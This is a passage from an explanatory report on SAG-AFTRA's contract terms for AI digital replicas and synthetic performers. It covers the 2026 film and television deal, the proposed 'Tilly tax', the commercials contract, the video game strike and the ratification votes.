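Replica Studios shut down on June 30, 2025, less than 18 months after the announcement and too soon to become much of a model for the industry. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* reported that the company had struggled to raise money and could not become profitable, while ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Microsoft were investing heavily in AI speech. The company did not blame the union's terms. It is unclear how much union members earned from their replicas, or whether the big-budget studios the union had hoped to attract ever licensed any.

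The larger dispute was over the Interactive Media Agreement, which covers developers that make replicas themselves. Elmaleh had said in January 2024 that this contract needed binding rules on transparency, consent and pay like those Replica had accepted. The union also wanted payment for training AI on members' performances. Talks stalled, and on July 25, 2024, the union announced a strike by members who worked on video games. AI protections were the remaining "sticking point".

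Members ratified a new video game contract in July 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* identified its treatment of AI as the notable change, ahead of the wage increases and safety rules. In March 2024, voice actors had already ratified the union's first animation voice contract to include protections against the misuse of AI. Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, reported that members approved its successors in October 2026.

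## The 2026 contract and what became of the 2023 objections

In 2023, SAG-AFTRA told members it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers. In 2025, Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that is not a replica of any real person, drew wide attention, and many actors spoke out against it. Actors worried that AI characters could threaten their livelihoods, and some wanted payment if AI companies used their likenesses to create such characters, according to the Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios*.

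Members also elected a new president that year, the actor Sean Astin. He defeated Chuck Slavin, a background actor and former board member of the union's New England local, who later opposed the contract Astin helped negotiate. Astin chaired the negotiating committee, and Crabtree-Ireland was again chief negotiator. Talks with the AMPTP opened in February 2026, about four months earlier than usual. They paused in March so the studios could bargain with the Writers Guild, resumed on April 27, and produced a tentative deal on May 2.

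### The "Tilly tax"

The union entered the talks seeking a payment that people in Hollywood called the "Tilly tax". A production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund whatever it would have paid a union member to play the role. Swezey (2026) reported in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* that the aim was to make synthetic performers as expensive as real actors. In March 2026, Crabtree-Ireland said economic incentives had to "drive work for humans".

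The studios refused the payment, which two studio sources called a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Studios have generally resisted contract terms for technology they have not yet used, which contributed to the deadlock over AI in 2023. But the rule they accepted instead covers the same hypothetical use, so their explanation is a better reason for refusing a fixed price than for refusing to regulate synthetic performers at all.

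Advertisers had already agreed to a version of the Tilly tax in SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, which the union negotiated with a committee representing advertisers and their agencies. If a commercial shows at least one human actor on camera, the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees (a session fee is the basic payment for a day's work on a commercial) for each synthetic performer, plus benefit contributions and, where they apply, the fees for running the commercial and keeping it available. The money goes to the union's benefit funds, according to its summary of the terms (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). An advertiser generally owes an actor at least 1.5 session fees for using her digital replica, so it saves little by choosing a synthetic performer instead.

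The payment is less certain when a commercial has no human actors on camera, because the two sides then have to bargain over the amount. The union's summary refers to "the amount of the contribution payable", but *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), written by the lawyers who negotiated for the advertisers, adds the words "if any". An advertiser that replaced its whole cast could therefore try to argue that it owed nothing.

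The commercials contract also prohibits using synthetic performers mainly to save money on actors. An advertiser that does so must pay the benefit plans what a human would have earned. The parties also agreed that the word "performer" has always referred only to humans, which resembles the definition Bateman wanted for films. But advertisers can still use synthetic performers, so a definition alone would not have achieved her goal. Members approved the contract by 96.90% to 3.10%, SAG-AFTRA reported.

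### What studios must do to use a synthetic performer

The film and television deal has no fixed payment. Its terms appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers agreed to "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and said they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brought "significant additional value" to the production. A producer who wants to use one has to go through several steps:

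1. The producer notifies the union and explains what value the synthetic performer would add. It must be better for the production than a human actor and also better than a digital replica of one.
2. The producer and the union bargain. Crabtree-Ireland told the America's Work Force Union Podcast that this window lasts about 26 days in total.
3. If they don't reach an agreement and the producer goes ahead anyway, the union can take the case to arbitration.
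4. If the arbitrator finds a violation, the damages are not necessarily limited to what a human actor would have earned.

The union has no veto, and the parties did not define "significant additional value". The producers also stated only what they "do not intend" to do, which is weaker than promising not to do it. The union can seek damages if a producer breaks these commitments, but an arbitrator might have to decide what counts as breaking a statement of intent.

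If a studio had used a synthetic performer in place of the actor whose replica did three days of work at $1,500 a day, the Tilly tax would have cost it $4,500. Under the 2026 rule, the studio might persuade the union to accept less if it met the test, but it could owe more if it violated the rule. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap, "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent." He also expected the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around shooting schedules and the availability of sets and actors. The delay would matter less to a studio that planned to use a synthetic performer from the start.

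Comparing synthetic performers with replicas makes the test harder to pass. Producers had told the union they might need a synthetic performer for scenes too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. Crabtree-Ireland said the union would then ask why they couldn't use a member's replica, which requires consent and pay. He saw "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, a studio would struggle to show that a synthetic performer added much on screen.

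A synthetic performer might still save money, and the film and television summary does not specify whether savings count as "value". The commercials contract, by contrast, prohibits using synthetic performers mainly to save money. Crabtree-Ireland also acknowledged that a producer might want a synthetic performer to play a character who is synthetic in the story. Studios could use that argument more often if they wrote more such characters.

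The union did not get a complete ban, but Crabtree-Ireland called the rule "a very strong disincentive" in AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026). He repeated the union's 2023 argument that a ban would not reach companies outside its contracts, and added that studios feared being at a disadvantage against them. That competition explains why studios resisted a ban, but it does not show that a ban limited to their own productions would have been unenforceable.

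### How the 2023 objections fared

The table compares objections to the 2023 AI rules, and gaps in those rules, with the 2026 terms in the Association of Talent Agents' summary.

| Objection or gap | 2026 term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A studio could rely on a rewritten script to alter a performance without consent | "Scripted" refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day she performed the scene | Met |
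| Independently created replicas had no minimum pay | Studios must pay at least the day performer rate, plus residuals if a human would earn them for the same performance | Met |
| Studios could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent | Studios need consent, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027 | Partly met |
| The rules for employment-based replicas assumed that the performer took part physically, usually in a scan | Replicas made from a production's ordinary footage have the same protections | Met |
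| Studios could sell replicas to other companies | The seller remains responsible for following the replica rules unless the union approves the buyer, which must commit to them in writing | Partly met |
| Synthetic performers could take human roles | Studios must notify the union, bargain and show "significant additional value" | Partly met |
| Studios could train AI on members' work without consent or payment | Studios must notify the union of certain training licenses and discuss them if asked | Unmet |
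| Actors could lose a job by refusing a scan | Studios need a business reason to ask for a scan, but don't automatically have to disclose it | Unmet |

The change on pay addresses Sharma's complaint that a studio could get an actor to agree to an independently created replica "for a buck". The change on scripts closes one loophole, but the summary does not define how far a studio can depart from the original script while keeping the work "substantially" the same.

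The rule on scans addressed new technology. By 2026, studios could build a replica from footage shot for the film without scanning the actor, and they might have argued that the 2023 rules for employment-based replicas did not cover such replicas. The union fixed this at the next negotiation, as its leaders had said it could once it had terms to build on. But the 2023 wording needed repair within three years, and the new contract lasts four, so its wording may also become outdated before the contract expires.

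Because of the delay, the dubbing terms don't cover productions that start shooting before July 2027. Studios can still use replicas to dub those productions without asking, even years later.

Sharma and Cravens had complained that actors would have to agree to a scan to get work, and this main objection to replicas remains. A studio must now have an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, which may discourage routine scanning of every actor. But the actor may never hear the reason, and the summary includes no rule against hiring someone else if she refuses. The commercials contract is slightly better for performers. If an advertiser doesn't ask for consent until the actor arrives to make the replica, she can refuse in good faith. The advertiser can then let her go but must pay her for the day.

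The new terms on AI training do not require consent or payment either. A studio must notify the union only if an unaffiliated company pays it to license performances for training a generative AI system that is publicly and commercially available. If the union asks, the two sides then discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". A studio that trained its own system on its films would not have to notify the union. In 2023 the union told members it could return to the issue if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training required consent (SAG-AFTRA's answers to members). The screenwriters' 2026 deal also requires notice of licenses but not payment, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*. Advertisers, by contrast, agreed not to train generative AI on work under the commercials contract without the union's consent.

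The union also made gains on storing replicas and on using them during strikes. During a strike, studios can no longer use a replica in ways that require consent if the performer could have refused to work, even if the performer had already consented. Studios must also limit access to replicas and make reasonable efforts to keep them secure. They cannot use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the production, except for security. They also cannot use a child's replica to show the child nude or in a simulated sex scene.

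Modine had worried that studios would keep scans forever. The summary still gives no date for deleting them. Under the commercials contract, an advertiser must delete a replica within 90 days after its right to keep it expires.

### Slavin's criticism and the four-year term

Slavin opposed the deal, saying it "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers" when the union should have drawn "a firm line" to protect human performers and their jobs. His objection is more convincing about replicas than about synthetic performers. The contract lets digital replication count as human performance under the new test, and the union plans to suggest replicas when studios ask for synthetic performers. This protects consent and pay, but it also makes a replica the union's preferred substitute when a studio doesn't want to film an actor in person. Bateman had wanted to limit replicas to scenes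 that could kill someone.

The 2026 terms on synthetic performers are stricter than those of 2023, which did not require a studio to justify using one. Slavin is right that the union still hasn't prohibited synthetic performers.

Other critics inside the union thought the test was too vague and expected studios to push its limits. The union answered that the test and the threat of arbitration would confine synthetic performers to a handful of unusual cases (Maddaus 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, Variety). Astin said the deal was "in the vanguard of what any industry wants to achieve". Crabtree-Ireland said the rules would keep synthetic performers "the exception in our industry instead of the rule". Whether they do depends heavily on how arbitrators read the test's undefined phrase. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, saw some benefit in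 leaving it open, because the union and studios could work out the details on real projects and write a more concrete rule next time.

The agreement runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. Until it expires, the union cannot strike over synthetic performers, though it can still bargain over individual uses and take violations to arbitration. Some members thought four years was too long when AI was changing so quickly. The usual three-year term would have let the union renegotiate in 2029.

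The studios had asked for the extra year. A longer period without strikes was the AMPTP's top priority in its 2026 talks with all the Hollywood unions. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union agreed only after the employers "made it worthwhile to members". The package included raises of 3% a year, higher health contributions and a plan to merge the union's two pension funds. The magazine did not identify which gain the union received for the fourth year, so members had no clear way to judge that trade.

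### The 2026 vote

The national board approved the deal with 89% of the vote, slightly more than the 86% in 2023. Maddaus reported that a handful of the dissenters objected to the pension merger, so the votes against the deal were not necessarily about AI. The union released the terms after the board vote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Members voted from May 14 to June 4.

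They ratified it by 91.42% to 8.58%, but turnout was only 19.25%, about half the 2023 level, as TheWrap reported. The share of all eligible members who voted yes therefore fell:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 38.15% | 19.25% |
| Yes, share of ballots | 78.33% | 91.42% |
| No, share of ballots | 21.67% | 8.58% |
| Yes, share of eligible members | About 30% | About 18% |
| No, share of eligible members | About 8% | Under 2% |

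From 2023 to 2026, the share of eligible members voting yes fell by about two-fifths and the share voting no fell by about four-fifths. Approval among those who voted rose because opposition fell faster than support. Some former opponents may have found the new AI rules acceptable, but others may not have voted. The 2023 vote followed a strike and an organized campaign against the deal. The 2026 talks were free of drama and most people expected ratification, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Members on either side therefore had less reason to vote.

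The pension merger makes the result harder to read as a judgment on AI. The Screen Actors Guild and AFTRA, a union for broadcasters and other performers, merged in 2012 but kept separate pension plans. Some members earned too little under either plan to qualify for a pension, though their combined earnings would have been enough. Crabtree-Ireland said merging the plans would give pensions to nearly 1,000 more members a year. Members who stood to benefit had a strong reason to vote yes, whatever they thought of synthetic performers.

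The pension plan merger was also a reason for some to vote no. Peter Antico, a former candidate for secretary-treasurer, called it a "recipe for disaster". Opponents remembered that the union's health plans had merged in 2017 and cut benefits significantly a few years later. Union leaders replied that the cases were different and that actuarial projections showed the merged pension plan would be stable. The merger still needed the agreement of other employers who pay into the plans.

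### Animation and Netflix

New television animation contracts with the AMPTP soon adopted the AI improvements from the 2026 live-action deal and kept the existing protections for animation performers, according to Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. The union's executive committee unanimously approved the main television agreement. Members ratified the contracts on October 29 by roughly 95% to 5%, and Ray reported that the contracts also run until June 30, 2030.

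*SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract* (Fuster, 2026) reported that on November 17 the union reached a tentative agreement with Netflix on a separate contract. Netflix has also signed the TV/Theatrical contract, but the union has negotiated with it separately since 2019 because its business differs from the older studios'. The previous Netflix contract, from 2022, extended coverage to voice actors who record dubs, whose work AI dubbing could replace. The union planned to publish the new terms after the national board voted on them.
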